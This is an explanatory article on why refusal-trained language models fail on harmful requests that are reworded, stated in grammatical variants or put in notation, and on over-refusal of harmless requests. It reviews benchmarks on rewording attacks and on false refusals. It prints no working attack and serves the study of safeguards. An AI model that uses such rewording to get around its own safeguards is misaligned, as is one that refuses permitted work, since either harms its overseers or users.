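# Why safety-trained language models miss harmful requests put in abstract form

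## Refusal training and two kinds of abstract reformulation

Large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, write text by predicting what is likely to come next. They learn from very large amounts of text and pick up much that their developers don't want them to pass on. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This training works well on plainly worded requests but has proved less reliable when someone puts the same request in technical, formal or mathematical terms. Researchers partly understand why, and developers have a partial remedy. The account below explains both without describing how to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards.

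### Learning to refuse

The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is by example. Developers pair harmful requests with answers that decline them, then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on this small, chosen set until it is likely to answer similar requests in the same way. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides these answers into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale, which may be generic or may name the requested action and what is unsafe about it. The stock statement hardly changes from one request to the next, so an example that contains nothing else shows that a request should be declined but not why. The model has to infer the reason from what the declined requests have in common, which may well include both subject matter and wording.

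Comparisons carry more information than single examples do. Annotators read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. In the standard version, if answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the reward model's estimate of the chance that an annotator prefers A is

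1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers. If annotators consistently prefer a refusal when the request is harmful, refusals score well there.

Refusal training has several variants. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) mention direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI model guided by written principles judges harmlessness in place of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, describes RLHF as the main way of fine-tuning models, but cautions that human approval is a flawed proxy for good behaviour because annotators make mistakes and models can learn to flatter them.

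All of these methods train the model on verdicts without showing it the rules behind them. Even Constitutional AI uses its written principles only to produce the verdicts. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a way to train a model on the policy itself, starting from one trained to be helpful without any safety data. Developers add the relevant part of the safety policy to each prompt, and a model writes out its reasoning, with references to the policy, and then an answer. The developers delete the policy text from the prompts before fine-tuning on these examples, so the model being trained has to learn what the policy contains because it can't read it in the prompt. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model that has access to the policy. OpenAI reported that its o1 model, trained this way, was better at avoiding harmful outputs than its predecessors and also more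 permissive with harmless prompts.

Developers also use adversarial training, in which they create prompts designed to make the model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. A drawback, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, is that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

### Safety classifiers

Training changes the model itself, while a safety classifier is a separate model, or a detector attached to the main model's internal activity, that screens requests or answers and can block them. In its account of the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. "Dual use" covers work that serves both defenders and attackers. The company sets the boundary cautiously, so a request has to look very clearly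 safe to get through. Some benign and low-risk requests are therefore blocked because they fall within what Anthropic calls the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Access controls and offline monitoring add further layers of protection.

Because these safeguards are separate from the model, a company can release the same model with different sets of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Separate safeguards also make test results harder to interpret, because a finished product's refusal rate may combine the model's own learned refusals with requests the classifiers caught. A tester who sees only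 the product's answers may be unable to tell them apart.

### Form, content, intent and harm

Wu and colleagues say that safety training should teach models to answer or refuse "according to intent, not presentation". This is a good slogan, but "intent" can mean two things. In their training data, an intent is *what* the person asks for, the plain request that several disguised versions share, whereas in ordinary speech it is *why* the person asks. Much of the confusion about refusals comes from mixing up these meanings, and it helps to separate four things.

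The form of a request is its wording, language and layout, and its content is what it asks for. Intent is the asker's purpose, and it is harmful when the asker means to cause harm. The harm an answer could do depends on the state of the world as well as on the answer itself.

A request's form, content, intent and harm can each vary while the other three stay the same. Translating the question "How long should I boil an egg so that the yolk stays runny?" into French, or shortening it to a search query, changes its form, but the answer is still about five minutes. Asking how long to boil a potato so that it holds its shape changes the content but keeps the sentence structure and the innocent purpose. Intent differs when one person asks the egg question to make her own breakfast and another types the same words to spite a flatmate who hates runny yolks. The text doesn't show this difference,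 and if the flatmate has already eaten, neither request leads to harm. Harm differs when a third person asks in the same words and for the same innocent reason as the first, but his eggs carry salmonella and the runny yolks make his family ill.

A model sees a request's form directly but has to infer its content. Intent and harm depend largely on facts outside the text. Anthropic acknowledges this about high-risk security work, where legitimate and harmful cases can involve identical actions and the difference lies in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The company's draft scale for rating safeguard failures shows how harm also depends on circumstances. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards and had it find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the draft scale would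 rate the failure as severe. The same model behaviour today would be rated zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

So refusal training has to focus mostly on a request's content and treat it as evidence of purpose and likely harm. The strength of that evidence varies widely, from requests that leave little doubt about the asker's purpose to a question about boiling times, which gives no indication of it.

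### Re-expression and removal of detail

Putting a request in abstract form can mean two quite different things.

Re-expression is stating the same content in another form or notation. The egg question might become an optimisation problem. A sphere of radius 2.3 cm has a core of radius 1.5 cm. It starts at 4 °C and goes into a bath at 100 °C, and heat travels through it about as fast as through still water. The outer layer sets at 63 °C and the core at 68 °C. Writing T(r, t) for the temperature at distance r from the centre after time t, find the smallest t for which

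T(r, t) ≥ 63 °C whenever 1.5 cm ≤ r ≤ 2.3 cm, and T(0, t) < 68 °C.

The problem no longer contains the word "egg", but anyone who knows some physics and has cooked could recognize one from the size, the two layers and the setting temperatures. The solution is still a little over five minutes, so solving the problem also answers the cook's question.

Removal of detail means stating a request so generally that it leaves out the particulars that showed its purpose. In this case the cook asks, "How does the temperature at the centre of a solid body change after the body goes into a hotter fluid?" A foundry engineer or a student could ask the same question. Nobody could infer from it that the body is an egg, because the question fits many situations equally well. The answer will be just as general. It will explain that heat moves inwards and that, for bodies of the same shape and material, the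 time needed grows with the square of the size. The cook will still have to supply the measurements and calculate the time.

The test is whether a competent reader could recover the original request from the text alone. If a reader could, and the request is one that a model ought to refuse, a model that answers has missed information that was in the text. Researchers call this failure mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not reach. If no reader could recover the request, it is much harder to call the answer a mistake, because a careful human expert would have found nothing to detect either. Better training cannot supply evidence that the text does not contain, so any ground for refusing would have to come from elsewhere, such as knowing who is asking.

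The boundary between the two kinds of reformulation is not sharp. Readers differ in competence, and a writer can remove detail gradually. Some people will still guess that the sphere problem describes an egg if the temperatures are deleted, but hardly anyone will if the core is deleted too. Many reformulations also combine the two, putting a request into notation and dropping some of its details. But the two ends of the range call for different remedies, and readers can't tell which end a request came from if a report says only that a model "failed to refuse an abstract request".

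### What tests of models have found

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) reworded 440 unsafe requests in technical terms. All eight models they tested on the new versions fulfilled more of them than of the originals, by 8 to 19 percentage points. The researchers counted an answer as fulfilling a request if it gave substantial help, even if it opened with an apology or disclaimer. Because the rewording was a paraphrase, this is evidence about re-expression, and the models had missed something they could have caught. The evidence is limited to the models of 2024, the most recent of which was GPT-4o.

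According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, many leading models now resist most known attack techniques, but people keep finding new ones. Users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request, and the success rate of attacks is falling but remains relatively high.

Anthropic published one of the larger tests that month in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. The company generated 5,000 harmful prompts for each of 14 policy areas and rewrote them to be less explicit about their purpose. The model responded harmlessly 99.18% of the time, almost exactly its rate on ordinary English-language requests. This strong result counts against any claim that rewording reliably defeats a recent model. However, the test covers abstract form only in a limited way. The prompts were single messages in English, and the card's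 sample rewrite tones down the stated purpose but keeps many revealing details and doesn't use formal notation.

In the same card, however, Anthropic reports that its staff reviewed about 700 exchanges with ambiguous requests and found that Opus 4.6 tended to take factual, technical questions at face value, sometimes giving technical details before establishing why the user wanted them. The information in Anthropic's examples was high-level or not overtly harmful, and the company adjusted the model's standing instructions in response to the finding. For Claude Opus 5, a later model in the same line released in July 2026, Anthropic again reported high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests.

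Other developers' models vary, and wording still has a large effect on some of them. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests for help with research misconduct such as fabricating data. When they reworded instructions as questions about whether the act was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. Some of that rise may come from the change in content, since the questions ask for a judgment rather than the work itself. Even so, a 52% refusal rate on the instructions is low for late 2026, and it suggests that performance on the most heavily policed topics does not carry over to every kind of harm.

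Refusal rates vary too widely across current models for a single figure to describe them. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave identical biological research prompts to a panel of models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. A high rate is not the same as good judgement, since three of the models refused more than half of the prompts that the benchmark's designers had written as legitimate research requests.

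## Why learned refusal depends on how a request is worded

Refusal rates differ between models partly because developers disagree about what a model should decline. But when a single model refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another, policy can't be the reason, because the policy is the same both times. The usual explanation is an argument with four premises:

1. The examples that teach refusal come in a narrow range of wordings.
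2. "Refuse if the request is harmful" and "refuse if the request is harmful and familiarly worded" fit those examples equally well.
3. Training does not reliably favour the rule that looks only at harm.
4. The model understands many more forms of request than the examples cover.

If all four are true, the model will answer some harmful requests that arrive in an unfamiliar form.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for this pattern and listed it as one of two ways safety training fails. The other is conflict between a model's safety objective and its other objectives. Naming the pattern doesn't establish its cause, and some of the premises have much more evidence behind them than others.

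### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, using 500 of each, all in familiar wording. The rule "refuse if harmful" and the narrower rule "refuse if harmful and familiarly worded" would both score 1,000 out of 1,000, because every training request is in familiar wording. They would also get equal scores on any further test from the same source, however large.

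If each rule then receives 100 harmful requests in unfamiliar wording, the harm-only rule refuses all of them and the narrow rule refuses none, a difference that could not be predicted from the training scores.

Two more rules fit the training set just as well. The set contains harmful and harmless requests in familiar wording, but none in unfamiliar wording. A rule that handles the familiar requests correctly can either refuse or answer harmful unfamiliar requests, and either refuse or answer harmless ones, so four rules get perfect scores. One of them over-refuses by rejecting everything in unfamiliar wording. A rule based only on wording would get 500 of the 1,000 familiar requests wrong, because it would have to treat them all alike. The examples therefore teach the model something about harm, and leave open only what it should do when the wording changes.

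Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the general result. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs, then the number of rules that fit is

k^(n − m)

and at any input the learner hasn't seen, these rules split evenly between the k outputs. In the toy case there are four kinds of request, two responses and two kinds seen in training, so 2^(4 − 2) = 4 rules fit. If a rule may treat each of the 100 test requests separately, about 10^30 rules fit, and half of them answer any given request. Ebtekar and colleagues also give a version for AI safety. Take any condition E that holds throughout training but not afterwards, and define "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise". Training a model on safe responses is then equally well described as training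 it on saferous ones. In the toy case, E is the familiar wording.

This counting argument is hard to dispute, but it proves very little by itself, because it applies to everything a model learns, including the many things that models generalize well. Someone who sees that a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11 will guess that it takes 0 to 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the same three points and gives −352 at 0, yet hardly anyone would guess it. Learners succeed by favoring some rules over others before they see any data, and how refusal generalizes depends on which rules the training of language models favors.

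*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reported that ordinary training can produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but may behave very differently in use. Its examples included medical imaging and language processing.

### Which rule training favours

Training tends to fit easy features first, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. A typical layout or an alarming word is easy to detect, but whether a request is harmful depends on how all its parts combine. The harm-only rule may therefore be hard for a network to compute, so training won't necessarily favor it, even though it has only one condition and the narrow rule has two.

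*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process during reinforcement learning for safety. In roughly the first 40 training steps, the reward rose quickly and the model's refusals came to depend on the standard formatting around each request. Between steps 40 and 100, that dependence shrank but refusals of harmless requests kept rising, which the researchers interpret as a shift from relying on formatting to relying on sensitive keywords. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum of 1 and the training signal weakened.

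The fading follows from the way one of their training methods, group relative policy optimization, works. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the method compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the failed answer has an advantage of about −1.7 and the others about +0.6. If all four earn 1, every advantage is zero, and training on that prompt no longer makes any answer more likely. A model that follows the narrow rule earns full reward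 on every familiar prompt, so training on those prompts cannot correct it.

This mechanism is plausible, but the three phases are an interpretation of training curves, and Liu and colleagues call their mathematical analysis heuristic. They worked with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which are small by current standards.

The same tendency is easier to see in a harmless case. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. When they asked about the same facts using patterns from other subjects, the accuracy of their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, fell from 94% to 40%. When they kept the original pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the trained answer 93% of the time. In their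 best-known example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern and no meaning.

The nonsense question is an extreme case. In the controlled experiments, models gave the trained answer to sentences filled with random words at most 28% of the time, so the opposites are better evidence. Shaib and colleagues also deliberately built the link between pattern and subject into the data, so their experiment shows that a model will learn such a link if the data contain one, but not how common such links are. They did find signs of similar behaviour in models they had not trained, including GPT-4o.

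Preference training can improve a model's answers without much changing how it groups actions internally. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) applied direct preference optimization to four open models, using 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions. After training, the models judged actions correctly about 69% to 78% of the time. But their internal groupings had almost no correlation with human judgements before training (0.05 to 0.06) and hardly changed. On HarmBench, a standard test of resistance to attacks, the trained models gave harmful answers 2 to 11 percentage points more often than before. This is indirect evidence about refusal training, because Li and colleagues trained the models to judge actions, not to refuse requests.

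None of these results shows whether the training method or the data is at fault. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background. If an ideal learner would make the same mistake given the same photographs, a better method won't help, and the classifier needs more information, such as pictures of ducks on grass. Otherwise, a better method might avoid the mistake. The corresponding question for refusal is whether more varied examples would be enough.

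### Why abilities reach further than refusals

A narrow refusal rule would do little damage if the model could understand only the requests the rule covers. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes systems that lose their abilities outside their training conditions from systems that keep their abilities but pursue the wrong objective. A model that fails to refuse an unfamiliar harmful request may give a useful answer if it understands the request, but otherwise its answer will be useless.

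Language models often keep their abilities when a request is reworded, because pretraining covers questions, instructions, textbooks, code and formulas. A model that has learned enough physics can solve the sphere problem described earlier even if the refusal examples included nothing like it.

The larger amount of pretraining data is an obvious reason for the mismatch. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) propose that safe behaviour may also be inherently harder to extend to new cases. They studied a simple kind of control problem, with and without a safety requirement to withstand disturbances. In each case, they examined how sharply the best controller, or rule for acting, changes as the task changes. They measured this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in output and the change in input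 that produced it. If the constant is 2, changing the task by 0.1 changes the best controller by at most 0.2. If it is 50, the same change could alter the controller by as much as 5, so having seen a similar task helps much less. They proved that under certain conditions the constant can be arbitrarily larger when the safety requirement applies.

The same pattern appeared in experiments with a simulated drone and with a language model that handled customer records. On the training tasks, the systems learned to copy a safe teacher about as easily as an unsafe one, but they carried the safe behaviour over to new tasks much less well than the unsafe behaviour.

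These experiments are only loosely comparable to rewording a request, because they changed the task and therefore the correct behaviour. When a harmful request is reworded, the correct response stays the same, which ought to make this the easiest kind of generalization. The theory may help explain why refusal does not generalize to new kinds of harm, but it gives little reason to expect failure when only the grammar changes.

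### A test using grammar

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) test the whole argument most directly in *Mood Matters*. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones that resemble them, all phrased as commands, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning. They then tested 16 open models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times. A separate classifier judged the answers, and a harmful request counted as a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful.

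Each of the 16 models had a failure rate 15 to 71 percentage points higher on its worst rewording than on the original commands. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three of the eight families this gap was wider in the larger model. The classifier agreed with human judgement on 91.7% of a sample of 120 answers. In nine of the ten disagreements, it recorded a refusal where the human saw compliance, an error that would make the failure rates too low.

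The ten tries push the figures the other way. If a model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, and the tries are independent, then the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

This measure makes sense for a determined person who can ask again, but it is less informative about an ordinary conversation. For a smaller model that Klerings and colleagues used in later experiments, the rise was 60 points within ten tries and a still large 24 points when the model gave one fixed answer to each prompt.

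#### The wording of the examples

The researchers then looked for a cause in the published training data for three of the model families, classifying the last sentence of each prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 59% to 87% of these sentences, depending on the family and the stage of training, and 96% to 97% of all the sentences were in the active voice.

This supports the first premise less than it may seem, because the figures describe all the data used after pretraining, most of which has nothing to do with safety. In two of the three model families, the safety examples alone had a more even mix of commands and questions, yet the models still failed on unfamiliar forms. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the heavy skew in the remaining data outweighed the balance in the safety examples. If they are right, the first premise must be restated to cover the wording of everything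 the model learns from at this stage, not only its refusal examples.

A retraining experiment gives firmer evidence. The researchers took a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse, and fine-tuned three versions of it, each on a sample of the same general data. The first version had no safety examples, the second had some phrased as commands, and the third had some in a mixture of grammatical forms. Safety examples made up about 1% of the data for the second and third versions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

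| Safety examples in training | Commands | Rewording with the most failures | Other six rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 27% to 86% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% | 5% to 58% |
| Mixed forms | 23% | 8% | 7% to 13% |

Training on safety examples phrased as commands eliminated failures on commands, but only reduced failures from 90% to 85% on the form the model handled worst. Using examples in a mix of forms reduced that figure to 8%. Since the wording of the examples was the main difference between the two versions, this is good evidence that a model trained on one form of request learns to refuse mainly that form. Scores on tests of general ability changed little.

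However, failures on commands rose from 0% to 23%, so the most familiar form became the weakest of the eight. The worst failure rate across all the forms therefore fell from 85% to 23%, rather than to 8%. The researchers suggest this happened because the model now had fewer safety examples phrased as commands, while the rest of its data still consisted largely of commands to obey. They used only a tenth of the original dataset, and the effect might shrink with more data.

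Two other details in the table complicate the toy case. The gap between forms existed even when the model had no safety examples, at 38% against 90%, so refusal training can't be its only source. Safety examples phrased as commands also reduced failures on all seven rewordings, by 5 to 36 points. The model therefore learned something between the narrow rule, which predicts no improvement on rewordings, and the harm-only rule, which predicts no failures. Its refusals weaken as the wording moves away from the examples.

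Wu and colleagues warn that if varied training examples use unusual forms only for harmful requests, a model may learn to treat the form itself as a reason to refuse.

#### Harm and wording inside the model

A model might answer a reworded request because it no longer recognizes the harm. To test this, Klerings and colleagues built a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to sort requests into harmful and benign. They fitted it only on commands and tested it on all eight forms. Its accuracy stayed near 70% on every form, compared with 50% for guessing, while failure rates varied widely. The benign requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones.

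The probe still picked up the signal after the grammar changed, which supports the premise that models understand requests in more forms than they refuse. The result was stable, but 70% is not high accuracy. In a separate analysis of 23 open models, Li and colleagues found that most represented typical cases of care and typical cases of harm in overlapping ways.

The last experiment tested whether wording affects refusal directly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked a feature that an automatic label linked to commands, and strengthened it while the model read harmful requests that it had previously answered. The model now refused all 97 of these requests across the seven rewordings. Three randomly chosen features, strengthened in the same way, produced refusals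 18% of the time on average. Strengthening similar features in two larger models produced refusals in 97% and 98% of cases.

The comparison with random features is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers chose their candidates from the features they calculated would raise the model's refusal signal most, and they set the strength high enough to push that signal past its usual level for refusals. Random features had no such advantage. A stricter control would use features that raise the signal equally but are unrelated to grammar. The automatic labels are also only rough summaries. Still, a feature related to phrasing can evidently change whether a model refuses, even when the request's meaning stays the same.

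The same experiment shows that refusal also depends heavily on harm. When the command feature was strengthened, the models refused only about half to two thirds of the harmless lookalike requests they had previously answered. Weakening the feature led to harmful answers for just 8% of the harmful commands. In a separate check on 60 everyday commands, the three models tested almost never refused. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a combination of harm and wording, and possibly on other factors. Wording matters most when a request is close to the boundary between being answered and being refused.

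### From open models to larger ones

All the models in that study are open and most are mid-sized. Larger commercial models may have had more varied safety training, but outsiders usually can't check this because developers rarely publish the data. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 370 harmful requests, each in a standard wording and four others.

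The study's results do not fit the simple version of the argument. No rewording increased harmful answers in every model. Of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the standard form, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those six the rewording reduced harmful answers. In many of the comparisons only a few answers changed, so the study could have missed moderate effects. If these models followed the narrow rule, unfamiliar wording should have made them less safe overall, but it mostly did not.

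Wording still affected individual requests. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe response in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the safety verdict never changed when the researchers gave two of the models the standard wording five times. Between 6% and 18% of harmless requests were also answered in the standard wording but refused in at least one other.

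Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the reworded requests kept the purpose of the originals, which many earlier studies did not do. A judging model classified 92% to 94% of requests as keeping their purpose under three of the four types of rewording, and 82% under the fourth. The fourth scored lower partly because it sometimes softened a request into an abstract question. In those cases the rewording also removed detail, so a safer-looking result could simply mean that the request was less harmful.

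The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Klerings and colleagues allowed ten varied answers and reported the form of request each model handled worst, while Zhou and colleagues took one answer at the least random setting and compared every form separately. Together they suggest a weaker conclusion than the four premises do. Refusal depends on wording in all the models tested, but in the larger ones unfamiliar wording doesn't consistently make harmful answers more likely. Claude Opus 4.6's strong result on Anthropic's reworded prompts is another reason not to treat the figures for open models as typical of the best current models.

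### From grammar to notation

Applying the argument to mathematical notation is an extrapolation, because a formal restatement may keep none of a request's vocabulary, whereas a grammatical rewording keeps most of it. *SafeMath* (2026) found that models specialized in mathematics tend to carry harmful content from word problems into their solutions. But word problems state that content in ordinary language, so the finding doesn't show what happens when symbols replace the words. The technical rewordings in *SORRY-Bench* are closer to this case, but they were also prose.

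Notation could have a larger or smaller effect than grammar. Formal notation is further from the usual safety examples, which suggests weaker refusals. But a model may fail to work out what the symbols describe and give a useless answer. A model that reasons in writing may also restate the problem in plain words before solving it, bringing back the wording its refusal training covered.

A direct test would use matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each written both in plain words and in notation. Independent readers would confirm that they could recover the original request from the notation alone, to rule out lost detail as an explanation. The researchers would separately ask the model to restate each formal request in plain words, and set aside any it didn't understand. They would then switch off any safety classifiers and compare how often the model refused the remaining formal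 requests and their plain versions. A lower refusal rate for the formal versions would be mismatched generalization in the strict sense. To test whether narrow training examples were the cause, the researchers could retrain the model with notation in both its harmful and its harmless examples and see whether the gap closed. Developers are best placed to do this, since they can switch off their own classifiers and report the rates without releasing the prompts.

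## Harmless requests that are refused for their wording

Refusals of harmless requests are also evidence about why models miss harmful requests put in abstract form. A model whose refusals depended only on harm would answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, as readily as "How do I stop a Python process?" If a model refuses only the first, something other than harm has affected the decision. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request over-refusal. The model may have learned a shortcut that reacts to wording, or its developer may have made it cautious.

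### Two tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others use figures of speech or ask about violence in video games. The researchers also made small edits to these questions to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, so that a model couldn't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6%. The researchers blamed "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe requests during safety training, but they couldn't check because Meta hadn't published the data.

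One of their own results suggests that caution also contributes to these refusals. Llama 2 came with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request, that stressed safety. Removing it, with no change to the model's training, reduced full refusals of safe questions from 38% to 14%. The model still did not fully comply with any of the unsafe questions.

For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) generated test questions automatically. One language model wrote harmful requests and turned them into harmless ones that might still be refused, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. The collection has 80,000 harmless prompts and 600 harmful ones for comparison. About 1,000 of the harmless prompts form a hard set, chosen because at least three leading models had refused them. Scores on the hard set therefore overstate how often ordinary users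 have harmless requests refused.

XSTest has since become too easy for leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused at most 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions, but 15% to 45% of the harmless prompts in FalseReject, a newer set. On OR-Bench's hard set, a safety classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier, rather than the model's training, therefore caused nearly three quarters of these false refusals. This fits with Anthropic's report that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

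### Caution without a shortcut

A developer can choose to accept false refusals, and Röttger and colleagues thought it reasonable to tolerate some if the model became much safer. The safety margin that Anthropic builds into its classifiers can cause many false refusals. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%, almost always because of restrictions on cybersecurity content. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 also refused many medical questions that other models answered.

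Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates caution from the ability to tell cases apart. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(98%) ≈ 2. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that a model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about −1. The second model wrongly refuses about three times as many harmless requests, but it tells them apart from harmful ones equally well.

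In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these formulas to 13 models that received the same requests under different system prompts. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models. Making the instructions more explicit lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but left d′ between 2.35 and 2.41. So instructions can produce many extra false refusals without changing how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. There is less evidence for the three frontier models, which were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

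The best-known result from OR-Bench has the same problem. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusal rates on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. This correlation could arise because some models are more cautious than others, or because some are more sensitive to alarming words, which appear in both sets of prompts.

Changing a request's wording while keeping its content fixed can separate the explanations, because a policy about content, however strict, treats the same content the same way. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports an accidental example from a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a sure payoff and a gamble. In one task, 89% of tries ended in refusal when the gamble was listed first, compared with 1% when the sure option was first. That order should not affect any judgement about harm. However, the refusals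 came from a safety filter, so they show that a current safeguard can react to wording but provide little evidence about the model's own training.

### Harmless details in harmful examples

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the source of false refusals in the training data. One of their harmful examples asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Most of its parts are harmless, such as asking for help, making a video and promoting a product. A model that learns to refuse the whole request may also learn to associate refusal with these parts.

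To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. They then gave these harmless leftovers, which they call refusal triggers, to a version of Llama 3 that someone had modified to refuse very little. It refused 3.6% of them before safety training and 71.4% afterwards. Next they rewrote the triggers in three steps:

| Version of the trigger | Share refused after training |
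|---|---|
| Original | 71.4% |
| Paraphrase that keeps every person, object and action | 70.6% |
| One detail may be dropped | 64.3% |
| Any details may be dropped | 45.4% |

Xue and colleagues correctly conclude that refusals fall as requests become less similar to the training examples, but almost none of the fall comes from wording. Paraphrasing changed the result by about two requests in 250, and refusals dropped sharply only when details were removed. The model seems to have learned to refuse certain subjects, whatever the phrasing. This is still a shortcut, because the subjects are harmless, but it doesn't depend on a surface feature, so rephrasing a harmful request would not get around it.

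Some of the 71% may also be blanket refusal. A model trained the same way, on the harmful examples mixed with about 22,000 general-purpose ones, refused 57% of ordinary conversational requests and 96% of school maths problems. Replacing the general-purpose examples with 248 harmless ones built from the triggers cut those figures to 21% and 1%. The improvement is large for so few examples, but the theory doesn't explain it well because maths problems have little in common with the triggers. The model also answered more harmful requests, a common trade-off in methods of this kind. The study covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases.

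### The effect of single words

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, worked at a finer scale, with eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They added a word associated with harm to the end of a prompt and recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. They then did the same with a neutral word of similar length and took the difference:

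D = h(prompt + harm word) − h(prompt + neutral word)

Here h is a long list of numbers that describes the activity. The researchers averaged D over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, which left a single pattern that most harm words shared. They could then score any word by how far it pushed the activity along this pattern, and they scored 71,583 words for one model. When they added 40 words from across the range of scores to new prompts, a word's score predicted its effect on refusal, with a rank correlation between 0.54 and 0.96 depending on the model.
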